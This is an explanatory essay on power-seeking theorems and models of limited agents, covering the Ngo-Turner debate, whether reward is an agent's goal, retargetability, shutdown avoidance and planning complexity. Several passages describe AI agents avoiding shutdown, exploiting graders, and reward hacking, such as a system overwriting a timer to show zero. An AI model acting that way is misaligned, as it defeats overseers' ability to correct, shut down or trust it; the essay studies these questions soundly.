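A state is powerful for the algorithm if the algorithm tends to do well from there. This definition is coherent and doesn't assume godlike agents. But to use it, we have to know what the algorithm would do in each environment, and Ngo said a theory of optimal policies leaves out that information.

Ngo posed a practical challenge. Suppose someone hands you a human, or a computer emulation of one living in a simulated ancestral environment. Is it safe? How would you make it safer, and what happens if you keep selecting for intelligence? Ngo thought theorising about optimal policies would make people worse at answering these questions. Turner remained highly sceptical throughout the exchange.

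### Learned goals

Ngo's last objection is that the theorems compare reward functions, but a trained agent acts on whatever goals it picked up while learning to earn reward. This applies regardless of computing power. It may be easy to train neural networks to follow rules and very hard to train them to plan towards outcomes. Agents could then do well on almost every reward function without ever developing instrumental goals such as staying in operation. Turner agreed that this was an important consideration, but replied that we can still use the theorems to predict what a superintelligence won't do, assuming its goals match the reward function.

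This objection is stronger because optimality doesn't constrain what a policy does in states the agent never reaches. Suppose a robot never has a chance to interfere with its off switch during training. Even if training finds an optimal policy, the robot might do anything when it first gets that chance, because what it would do there never affected its reward. We therefore can't predict what it will do from a theorem about optimal policies for the training environment.

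### Turner's change of mind

Turner already had doubts in 2021, when he told the podcast AXRP that objective maximisation was an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties we want from a powerful AI system. He later added a note to the exchange with Ngo, saying that he had been "very wrong to disagree" and that ignoring the point had made his work much less useful. He still thought the theorems were interesting, but as results about the utility functions an agent uses internally when it plans.

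In May 2023 he also put a warning at the top of one of his own posts, which extended the theorems beyond MDPs. He called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because reward functions aren't goals, real policies aren't optimal, and reward usually serves to adjust the network, in his view.

The post itself shows how a result can be correct but irrelevant. An agent watches a screen of black and white pixels and flips one pixel per step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and its later commands do nothing. With four pixels and four steps, dying leaves one possible sequence of images, while flipping the second pixel first leaves 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If the agent's utility depends only on the images and we assign utilities at random, there is a 64 in 65 chance that the agent survives in the best of these 65 sequences.

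If the agent's utility also depends on the commands it sends, survival is optimal only half the time, because a dead agent can still send 64 different sequences of commands. Turner concluded that optimal behaviour would then look like "random twitching". The agent's abilities and surroundings are the same in both cases. To know which theorem applies to a real system, we would have to know what its goals are about, which we can't learn from the mathematics.

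### Reward as a signal that updates a network

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward is a signal that changes a network during training, and that the network need not represent reward or have it as a goal. Many researchers had expected sufficiently capable agents to pursue reward for its own sake.

We can see this in REINFORCE, one of the algorithms the essay covers. In its simplest form, the training program updates the network after each attempt by the rule

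θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s).

Here θ is the network's adjustable numbers, α is the step size and G is the reward that followed the action. π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in state s, and the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. Suppose a robot picks up a piece of rubbish with probability 1/2, and a single number, the log-odds, controls that probability. If it picks up the rubbish and receives a reward of 1, then with α = 1 the log-odds rise from 0 to 0.5 and the probability rises to about 0.62. If the reward is 0, neither changes. The rule that modifies the network uses the reward, but the network may never receive it as an input.

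Turner suggested calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid its associations with pleasure. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, and the robot later works out what the button does. Its training has strengthened whatever led it to bin rubbish. If the robot pressed the button itself, that would strengthen its tendency to do so, and Turner saw no reason why a robot that cares about rubbish would want that. It might avoid the button, because an agent that came to care about the button would stop putting rubbish away.

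He accepted that some algorithms do make an agent seek reward. In value iteration, a huge reward in a distant state raises the value of neighbouring states, then of their neighbours, until the agent heads for it even from far away. Such an agent would have to seek out cocaine if taking it were rewarding enough. But people don't explore every option, and a real robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

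Turner answered the argument that training selects for agents with high reward by saying that evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce creatures that care mainly about fitness. Selecting for reward also selects for everything correlated with reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as strongly as it favours agents that seek reward.

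### Objections to the essay

This last argument assumes that reward and its correlates never diverge in training, which critics doubted. Suppose a grader accepts 50 wrong answers in every thousand. An agent that understands the grader and aims at its approval can also get rewarded for those 50, so training should favour it over an agent that just tries to answer correctly. Defenders of the essay replied that an agent might learn to care about the task early on, while doing the task and getting approval still coincide. Once it understood the difference, it might avoid exploiting the grader's mistakes in order to protect its existing goal. That is possible, but only if the agent acquires the goal before it understands the grader.

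Turner has since dropped an argument that relied on this order. He had thought that agents would know nothing about reward early in training, just as people value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), he acknowledged that language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. He would consider himself wrong if, more than 70 per cent of the time, a trained system chose to get reward without doing the task rather than do the task without reward, and got that reward by interfering with the reward signal itself.

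That test excludes what Turner calls specification gaming, in which a system earns reward through an unintended solution, such as a program with the expected test answers written into it. Readers who replied to the 2025 essay questioned whether the line is so clear. One AI system that had to minimise a program's running time overwrote the timer to show zero, and readers disagreed about whether the timer was part of the task or part of the reward mechanism. Another reader thought that recent models aim to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what the grader checks than to what people intend, and that this could become dangerous for similar reasons. Turner had compared reward-seeking to drug addiction, but a commenter noted that drugs make people less capable, whereas pursuing reward would probably make an AI system more capable.

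Others objected that the essay's scope was too broad, because an agent that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the highest has reward as its target by construction. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network's choices directly without building a model of the environment. One critic still called the essay harmful because readers took away a much broader claim, and insisted that people and language models do optimise reward. But the type of algorithm doesn't determine whether the trained network pursues reward, since model-free training can produce a network that does and training with a model can produce one that doesn't.

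Ngo agreed with the central point but thought Turner had stated it far too strongly and that fewer people were making the mistake than he supposed. *Risks from Learned Optimization* had warned three years earlier that nobody knew how to train an agent to optimise a specified reward function. Turner replied that researchers who accept this in the abstract often forget it elsewhere. Part of the problem is that the usual language is ambiguous. Turner complained about a sentence in the survey by Kaelbling and colleagues in which the agent's job is to find a policy that maximises long-run reinforcement. The sentence is correct as a description of the learning algorithm and becomes a mistake only if we read it as a description of the trained network's goal.

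*Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) makes a related distinction between target states and success metrics. A system whose training has ended still chooses actions but no longer learns from feedback, while people keep learning as they act.

*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) endorses a narrower version of Turner's claims but adds that the people who build AI systems aim for high reward. If one algorithm yields too little reward, they can try another. This creates pressure towards high-reward policies even if no network reasons about reward. We therefore still need to know whether such policies resemble optimal ones.

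### When provable properties carry over

We can know things about a policy that nobody can compute, as with the maze of a trillion rooms. The theorems of Turner and colleagues likewise describe optimal policies without computing them, and the complexity of the real world doesn't make them false. Ngo therefore also needs the premise that the properties we can prove don't carry over to trained agents. His points about shortcuts and learned goals support this premise more strongly for some properties than for others.

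At least one very limited agent does keep its options open, much as the theorems would lead us to expect. A traditional chess program searches several moves ahead and scores the positions it finds there. Experimenters replaced the scores with random numbers and made the program play against itself at different search depths. The versions that searched deeper consistently won, apparently because they kept more legal moves open. A branch that leads to more positions is more likely to contain the highest random number. The program was nowhere near optimal and had no sensible goal, but it kept its options open because it searched through outcomes and picked the one with the highest score. This fits Turner's later view that the theorems are about planning.

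A follow-up to the theorems, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drops the assumption that agents are even approximately optimal. It relies instead on retargetability, which means that changing a decision procedure's parameters can redirect it to many different outcomes. Turner writes on his website, TurnTrout, that he prefers this paper to the original, and he calls the study of optimal policies "misleading as an alignment frame".

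Suppose the earlier agent with four exits, one of which is shutdown, can examine only two. It picks the two at random and takes the better one. Shutdown is in the pair half the time and is the better exit in half of those cases, so with random goals the agent shuts down 25 per cent of the time, as often as an optimal agent would. An agent that picked an exit blindly would also shut down 25 per cent of the time, so the figure alone isn't evidence that an agent is trying to survive.

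The figure would change if training gave the agent a habit of accepting shutdown whatever its other goals were. Changing those goals would then no longer make it avoid shutdown, so the argument from retargetability would fail, however capable the agent was. Ngo imagined a similar rule-following agent. To show that the theorems mislead us about shutdown, a critic has to argue that training tends to produce such agents, or agents that don't choose by comparing outcomes at all.

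Critics also need an alternative to optimal policies as a model of real agents. Turner's was shard theory, which describes an agent as a collection of context-dependent drives that past rewards have strengthened. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo objected that this isn't a theory or even a hypothesis, because it mostly restates the common assumption that neural networks are sets of heuristics. If he is right, shard theory can explain why a trained agent might differ from an optimal one but can't yet predict what it will do instead.

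## The case for a theory of limited agents

Some researchers agree that no machine could run an optimal policy for the real world, so they prove theorems about something more modest, such as the best program that a particular machine can run, an agent that is merely competent, or a decision procedure that is easy to redirect. Each proof replaces optimality with another assumption, and the results are useful only if real systems come closer to satisfying that assumption than to being optimal.

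### The best program for a given machine

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given everything it has perceived so far. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) argued that such agents exist only in trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time. AI researchers had usually aimed for something weaker, a program that finds the right action eventually, but a chess program of this kind might need 10^50 times more time than it has.

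They proposed bounded optimality instead. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E).

M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and E is a set of environments with a probability for each. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility when M runs program l in those environments. The definition of a perfectly rational agent also contains a maximum, but over every possible rule for turning perceptions into actions, including rules that no program could carry out in time.

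A computer with 8 megabytes (2^26 bits) of memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of these programs would score best at chess under tournament rules against a given population of grandmasters. Nobody knows which, but the machine can run it. A program that searches every line of play to the end of the game also fits in memory, but it would lose on time.

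Limits on computation can also change which behaviour is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If players with unlimited computation know how many rounds they will play, betrayal is the only equilibrium strategy. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman on players who are simple machines. If each has fewer internal states than some exponential function of the number of rounds, there is also an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. A theorist who treated limits only as a source of small errors by unlimited players would miss this equilibrium.

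### A machine that sorts mail

Russell and Subramanian worked out in full the example of a machine that reads handwritten postcodes and sends each letter to a bin. The machine has to finish with one letter before the next arrives, and it can use several neural networks, the slower of which are more accurate.

In a small version, network 1 takes 2 seconds and has a value of 0.2, network 2 takes 5 seconds and has a value of 0.5, and network 3 takes 7 seconds and has a value of 0.7. With a known deadline of 6 seconds, the best program runs network 2. Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds. Network 3 finishes in time only 30 per cent of the time, so running it alone has an expected value of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Running network 1 and then network 2 gives 0.2 if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds and 0.5 if it falls later. The expected value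 is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. No other sequence beats this, although network 2 alone does equally well.

They also simulated a sorter with forty networks to choose from. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware, and its advantage grew as arrival times became less regular.

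### Who finds the best program?

One objection is that finding the best program is itself an optimisation problem, and may be harder than the original one. A chess player chooses from a few dozen legal moves, while the designer of the chess program chooses from a set of possible programs whose number has 20 million digits. If nobody can compute the optimal policy, there seems to be little reason to expect that anyone can compute the optimal program.

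Russell and Subramanian made a similar objection to an earlier proposal by the statistician I. J. Good that an agent optimise its own deliberation as it goes along. Deciding which calculations are worth doing also takes calculation, and is often harder than the original decision. Bounded optimality avoids this problem because the designer does the optimising before the agent starts. For the mail sorter, an algorithm finds the best sequence of n networks in a number of steps proportional to n² times their total running time. The machine can then use that sequence for as long as letters arrive in the same pattern.

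They conceded that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve for richer kinds of program, so they also defined a weaker, asymptotic version. A program l has this property if there is a constant k such that

V\*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n, E)

for every rival program l′ and every n above some threshold. Here n measures how complex the environment is, V\* is the worst result in any environment of that complexity, and kM is the same machine made k times faster. In other words, the program needs only a faster machine to match any rival. Computer scientists allow the same kind of slack when they call a sorting algorithm optimal without worrying about constant factors.

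This weaker standard lets a designer build a good program without knowing the deadlines in advance. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and when the actual deadline comes it uses the best answer so far. Suppose another program, designed for the actual deadlines, produces its answer after T seconds. The first program's earliest run of at least T seconds takes less than 2T seconds, and that run and all the shorter ones before it take less than 4T seconds in total. On a machine four times as fast, the first program therefore has an answer at least as good by the same moment.

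Part of the design can also be learned. If a learning algorithm finds networks within ε of the best for their speed, and estimates their accuracy to within ε_q, then with high probability the resulting program is within ε + 2ε_q of the bounded optimum. Russell and Subramanian expected learning to play a large part in finding good designs, and thought the details of those designs might be "rather arcane".

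These replies work well for the mail sorter, where the designer only has to put components in order. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a large neural network. Training doesn't search every program that the hardware could run, so the network it produces may not be the best of them. Bounded optimality therefore addresses Ngo's complaint that optimal policies are impossible, but not that training may fail to produce an optimal policy.

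Cognitive scientists, including Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths, apply the same idea to people under the name of resource-rational analysis. They work out which strategy is best once the effort of thinking is counted, and compare it with what people do. For example, people who start from an arbitrary number when they estimate a quantity tend to give an answer too close to that number. Suppose someone starts 16 units from the truth, each adjustment halves the error, and the effort of each adjustment counts as much as 1.5 units of error. The best plan is to stop after three adjustments, with an error of 2 in the direction of the starting number. An apparent mistake may therefore be a sensible use of limited effort. But a researcher who can freely choose how much the effort counts can make almost any behaviour look sensible, so the strength of the explanation depends on independent evidence about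 how much the effort matters.

### A world bigger than the agent

Russell and Subramanian foresaw that if an agent learns while it acts and its program is too small, the program may never settle into a stable best configuration. It may have to keep rewriting itself as it goes out of date. In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton made a related argument, which they called the big world hypothesis. An agent much smaller than its world may be unable to represent the optimal policy, and can then only approximate it, however long it learns. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) concludes that such an agent should keep adjusting its approximation to recent experience, which researchers call tracking, instead of looking for a fixed solution.

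Suppose a robot has to open a door a hundred times in a row in each of a thousand rooms. In some rooms only the left-hand door opens, in others only the right-hand one, and the robot can remember just one yes-or-no fact. If it always tries the same side, it will be right about half the time. If it remembers which side opened last, it will usually make a mistake only on entering a new room, and only in about half the rooms, so it will be right about 99.5 per cent of the time. A robot that could remember a thousand facts could eventually learn every door, but this one could not, however much it practised.

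The small robot's program stays the same even when the fact the robot stores changes. Bounded optimality therefore still makes sense in a big world, but the best program for a small machine may be one that keeps learning for as long as it runs.

Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, argue that a small agent does well only if its designers choose carefully what information it takes in, keeps and discards. They also argue that existing test environments for continual learning change in unnatural ways and don't capture how much larger the world is than the agent. One way to create that difference in size is to limit how much information the agent can hold. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* criticises such explicit limits and instead treats the agent as part of the environment. An environment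 always has more capacity than an agent inside it, so no separate limit is needed.

However, the optimal policy for a big world may be simple, just as long multiplication is a short procedure that works without a table of every product. The argument therefore also needs the premise that acting optimally depends on more details than the agent can hold. This is plausible for the real world, where the best thing to say to someone may depend on facts about that person, and there are billions of people. But an agent might ignore most of these details and still get almost as much reward. The big-world argument is a good reason to doubt that more training would eventually make a real agent optimal, but we can't use it to work out how far short the agent will fall.

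### Decision rules that can be redirected

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli built their theorem on retargetability, a property many decision procedures share, rather than on a description of one kind of limited agent.

Let p(X | θ) be the probability that a procedure brings about an outcome in the set X when its parameters have the setting θ. The parameters could be the utilities that an agent assigns to outcomes, or the reward function that designers use to train it. Given two sets of outcomes, A and B, the procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if there are n ways of rearranging its parameters that meet three conditions:

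1. Whenever a setting makes A likelier than B, each rearrangement makes B likelier than A.
2. Each rearranged setting is among those under consideration.
3. Two different rearrangements never produce the same setting, even when they start from different ones.

The theorem then follows by counting. Each setting that favours A has n partners that favour B, and no two settings share a partner, so the settings that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to one. When the theorem is about power, B is often the set of outcomes that require survival.

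In a simplified version of the earlier Pac-Man position, the player dies if he goes left and gets either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. We can assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in six ways. For each rule, the table shows how many of the six assignments make death more likely than survival, and how many make survival more likely.

| How the rule picks an outcome | Death likelier | Survival likelier | Equally likely |
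|---|---|---|---|
| highest utility | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| lowest utility | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| at random, with exponentially better odds for higher utilities (Boltzmann rationality) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| the better of two random draws | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| at random from outcomes worth at least 3 (satisficing) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| at random from the top two thirds (quantilising) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| at random from all outcomes | 0 | 6 | 0 |
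| always death | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Every rule except the last is retargetable from death to survival. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided the larger set contains copies of the smaller one. This includes an agent that settles for "good enough" and an agent that seeks the worst outcome, which survives as often as one that seeks the best.

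The counting argument therefore depends on the agent choosing among final outcomes and being able to bring about the one it chooses, not on the agent being optimal. If the agent chooses among immediate actions instead, the prediction can reverse, as in the Atari adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose he will die unless he climbs down. A rule that picks the action with the highest immediate reward will choose one of the other four for 80 per cent of reward orderings, so it tends to get him killed. A rule that picks the best screen a thousand steps later tends to keep him alive, because he can reach far more screens if he survives.

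An agent must also be able to reach the outcomes. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, can't find its way out of the first room of the game, so changing the reward for items in other rooms doesn't change where it ends up. A better explorer might stay in the first room to get a key, but it would leave to fetch a sword if we swapped the rewards for keys and swords. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, because an algorithm is more useful if people can train it for many different tasks. They thought the agents of 2022 posed no danger of this kind because those agents couldn't learn such complex sequences of actions.

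This assumption is much more realistic than optimality, and it gives a reason to expect the problem to grow as systems improve. But it doesn't hold for every capable system. A program trained only to copy recorded human behaviour, for example, has no table of utilities to rearrange. The theorem also counts settings that nobody picks at random, so Thorstad's objection about permutations still applies.

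### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to answer that objection by using training to narrow the set of possible goals. They assume that an agent learns a reward function as its goal, which may differ from the one its designers used. The training-compatible goals are all the reward functions under which the trained agent's action is best in every state it visited during training.

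Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the end of the level, so the training was compatible with both "get the coin" and "get to the end of the level". When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new state where it can either shut down, which gives a reward only once, or do something else. The agent can also reach some recurrent states, which are states it can keep returning to. Its discounted number of visits to such a state grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1, and the proof uses only states for which this number exceeds 1. For example, if the agent first reaches a state on the fifth step and can then stay there, γ has to be above about 0.72 for the proof to use that state.

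If the agent's goal makes shutdown the best choice, shutdown must have a higher reward than any of these recurrent states, since otherwise the agent would do better by visiting one of them repeatedly. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one recurrent state gives a new goal under which the agent no longer shuts down, because it can collect the higher reward more than once. The new goal is still training-compatible, because the agent never visited either state in training. With n such states, each goal that favours shutdown can be changed in this way into n goals that don't, so the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals. With nine recurrent states, that is at least 90 per cent.

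The proof requires a finite environment, a high discount factor and rewards that are never negative. The last condition matters because an agent that lost a point at every step while running would score higher by shutting down. The agent must also be unable to return from the new state to any state it visited in training. Tarsney objects more generally to power-seeking theorems that assume goals of this form, in which the agent adds up discounted rewards from separate moments.

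This result no longer requires the agent to be optimal for its designers' reward function in every situation, but the agent still has to act optimally for its own goal when it reaches the new state. The proof also assumes that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, and the result now depends mostly on this assumption. Training doesn't constrain rewards in states the agent never visited, so in the new state we are back to counting arbitrary reward functions.

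That seems too strong. Suppose designers trained an agent to accept shutdown in a million different situations. The theorem would give the same fraction for the next new situation as if they had never trained it on shutdown. By similar reasoning, an image classifier should fail on every new photograph, because most of the rules that fit its training pictures give the wrong answer on new ones. Classifiers often succeed, because training favours some of those rules over others. To predict whether an agent will accept shutdown, we would need to know how its training generalises, and it could generalise in either direction.

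Turner objected to the earlier assumption that trained networks learn and optimise reward functions at all. Krakovna agreed that the assumption was strong, but said that utility functions were still the best available formal account of goals and that she hadn't meant the result to cover language models. Another researcher defended the approach, arguing that an agent can act consistently with some reward function without representing one internally. Turner replied that anyone can fit a reward function to behaviour after the fact. I think the defence is correct but insufficient, because the theorem has to predict what the agent will do next.

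### What competence implies about knowledge

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what a competent agent must know, whatever its goals. Their assumption is a bound on regret, which is the agent's shortfall from the optimum. For every goal up to a certain complexity,

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) · (the highest probability that any policy could give it).

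An optimal agent has a failure rate δ of 0. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either repair a machine in ten steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The theorem shows that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out how its environment behaves. If P is the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another, an algorithm can produce an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, with

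|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The algorithm offers the agent choices between incompatible goals. To find out how often pulling a lever opens a door, for example, we can ask the agent to choose between opening the door at most k times in a hundred pulls and opening it more than k times. If the lever works 30 per cent of the time, a competent agent will switch from the second goal to the first when k is around 30, so we can estimate the probability from the value of k at which it switches.

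For a probability of 0.5, the error is at most about 0.075 for an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent on goals of depth 101. The bound is the same for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 901. For a rare event with a probability of 0.01, the first agent's bound is about 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent may know nothing about the event.

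The result also fails for agents that care only about what happens immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the size of a transition probability. For example, if the agent picks the button that is more likely to open a door, its choice doesn't show whether that button works 2 per cent of the time or 98 per cent.

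A simplified version of the algorithm was tested in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every trained agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was very small.

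A theory of limited agents replaces optimality with competence across many long goals. We can sometimes check this competence directly. An agent that achieves a goal 95 per cent of the time is within 5 percentage points of the best possible success rate, whatever that rate is. But when even the best policy would often fail, we can't measure an agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of that policy, without knowing how well the policy would do.

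The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. An environment with permanent shutdown breaks the second condition, so we can't simply combine this result with the theorems on shutdown. The result shows only that the policy contains the information in the model, not what the agent wants or even whether it uses the model to plan.

That still connects competence with the big-world argument. If a policy with low regret contains an accurate model of its environment, an agent too small to hold such a model can't have low regret on all long goals. Richens and colleagues similarly conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world.

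*World Models in Pieces* (2026) starts from the objection that general agents can't perform uniformly well on every task. It replaces the single bound with separate ones, each for a set of goals built around one transition. If the agent reliably achieves those goals, we can bound the error in its model of that transition without assuming that it is competent elsewhere. An agent that can't model its whole world may therefore still provably have an accurate model of the parts where it performs well. The paper focuses on high success rates over short horizons, whereas Richens and colleagues also allowed poor success rates over very long ones. Their proof needed only a small set of goals, so their assumption of competence at everything was already stronger than necessary.

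## How hard it is to compute an optimal policy in the worst case

Theorists of limited agents assume that no machine could run an optimal policy for the real world. The best formal support for this comes from complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Finding an optimal policy can be fairly easy, very slow or impossible for any algorithm, depending on how the designer describes the environment, how much of it the agent can see and how far ahead the agent has to plan.

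Computer scientists usually count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input size. An algorithm that takes n^2 steps on an input of size n takes four times as long when the input doubles in size, whereas one that takes 2^n steps takes twice as long when the input grows by a single unit.

### Environments listed in a table

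Suppose a designer can write out every state, action, transition probability and reward in a table. An algorithm can then find an optimal policy in polynomial time by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a sum subject to linear inequalities. Littman and colleagues state the method for costs. For rewards, it finds the values v(s) with the smallest total such that

v(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) for every state s and action a.

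In the earlier two-state example at γ = 0.9, the inequality for B is v(B) ≥ 2 + 0.9 · v(B), which gives v(B) ≥ 20. For A, the inequality for staying gives v(A) ≥ 10, and the one for leaving gives v(A) ≥ 0.9 × 20 = 18. The smallest values that satisfy all three inequalities are v(B) = 20 and v(A) = 18, which are the optimal values.

In 1995, Littman and colleagues wrote that the polynomial-time algorithms for linear programming were so slow in practice that people rarely used them. Value iteration is simpler. It repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and with N states and M actions, each round takes about N² × M multiplications. It needs more rounds for a patient agent, because the error shrinks more slowly when γ is close to 1. In the two-state example, about fifty rounds were enough to get within 0.1 at γ = 0.9, but getting that close at γ = 0.99 would take about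 760.

The office robot problem described by Boutilier and colleagues has 400 states and seven actions, so each round takes about 1.1 million multiplications, which is trivial for a laptop. If the state included thirty more yes-or-no facts and any state could lead to any other, each round would take about 10^24 multiplications. A machine that did 10^18 multiplications per second would need about two weeks per round.

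An algorithm can also be slow on a problem that isn't hard. Policy iteration starts with some policy, works out its values and then switches to better actions. Littman and colleagues describe a family of environments, due to Mary Melekopoglou and Anne Condon, on which one version of this algorithm is very slow. At each step, that version changes the action only in the lowest-numbered state where it can improve. With 100 states, it goes through 2^48 policies, or about 280 trillion, although the first and last policies differ in only one state. If the algorithm instead improves every state it can at each step, it takes polynomial time for any fixed discount factor.

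Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the tabular problem is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Adding processors therefore probably can't speed it up dramatically, although it can when the outcome of every action is certain. Chance thus makes even the tabular problem harder.

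### Short descriptions of huge environments

A table is an impractical way to describe a large environment. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2004) gives the example of ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. One sentence describes this environment completely, but the full table of probabilities has 2^10 × 2^10 × 10 entries, which is more than ten million. An environment with n yes-or-no variables has 2^n states. A designer could list 300 such variables on a few pages, but they produce about 10^90 states.

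A compact description gives a rule for how each action changes each variable. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk give an example in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, where an agent is trying to build a sandcastle and can dig a moat first. Digging succeeds half the time. Building succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't, and a failed attempt to build destroys an existing moat half the time. Even here, the best plan isn't obvious from the description. With three steps available, an agent that tries to build every time succeeds with probability 0.58, while one that starts by digging can't do better than 0.56.

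An algorithm that takes polynomial time in the number of states takes exponential time in the length of such a description. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk report that in general no algorithm can run in time polynomial in that length, even if it avoids going through all the states. If plans can be of any length, deciding whether some plan reaches a goal with at least a given probability is EXP-complete. This means that it is among the hardest problems in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. These hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

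If the number of steps is at most polynomial in the length of the description, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. An algorithm can explore one possible future at a time and reuse the memory for the next, but exploring them all may take exponential time. Most researchers believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, though nobody has proved it.

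Boutilier and colleagues note that operations researchers often avoid enormous state spaces by hand-crafting a model that leaves out irrelevant features. A human expert then does part of the work that the algorithm would otherwise do. A general-purpose agent would have to work out for itself which features it can ignore.

### Hidden states

When an agent sees only part of the state, the best action can depend on everything it has observed. With ten possible observations per step, there are 10^20 histories after twenty steps, and a policy has to give an action for each. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the optimal policy over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even if a table lists every state. If the agent gets no observations at all, a policy is just a list of actions and the problem is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NP, the class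 for which a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. Most researchers believe that a computer can't solve them quickly.

An agent might be able to compute each move as it comes even when the full policy is too long to write down. When states are hidden, this often won't work. According to Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, an agent most likely can't carry out an optimal policy using polynomial time and memory while acting, even if its designers have unlimited time to prepare.

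With no limit on the number of steps, the problem can become undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves this for the question of whether any plan succeeds with more than a given probability. It extends the result to a broad class of problems in which an agent has only probabilistic information about the state and acts for an infinite or indefinite time.

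### Why no algorithm can find every plan

*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) explains a proof by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton that underlies this result. The agent observes nothing, so its plan is a fixed sequence of actions. Each action moves the environment randomly between finitely many states, and the environment accepts or rejects the sequence at the end. The problem is to decide whether any sequence is accepted with high probability.

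The proof connects this to the question of whether a computer program ever halts, which Alan Turing showed no algorithm can answer for every program. It uses a very simple computer with two counters, which can run any program given enough time. To succeed, the agent has to write out a complete record of a computation that halts. At each step, the record shows a counter's value as a run of repeated letters, so five is written as five letters in a row.

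The environment can easily check most of the record, such as whether it starts and ends correctly. But it also has to check that the counters change correctly from one step to the next, for instance by checking that two runs have the same length. The environment has only finitely many states, so it can't count arbitrarily long runs and uses chance for this check instead.

Suppose the environment reads i copies of the letter a followed by j copies of b. It tosses a red coin twice for every a and an orange coin twice for every b. It also tosses a blue coin and a green coin once each for every letter. A coin is lucky if it comes up heads every time. A lucky red or orange coin is a vote that i and j are different, and a lucky blue or green coin is a vote that they are the same. If there are votes for both or for neither, there is no verdict.

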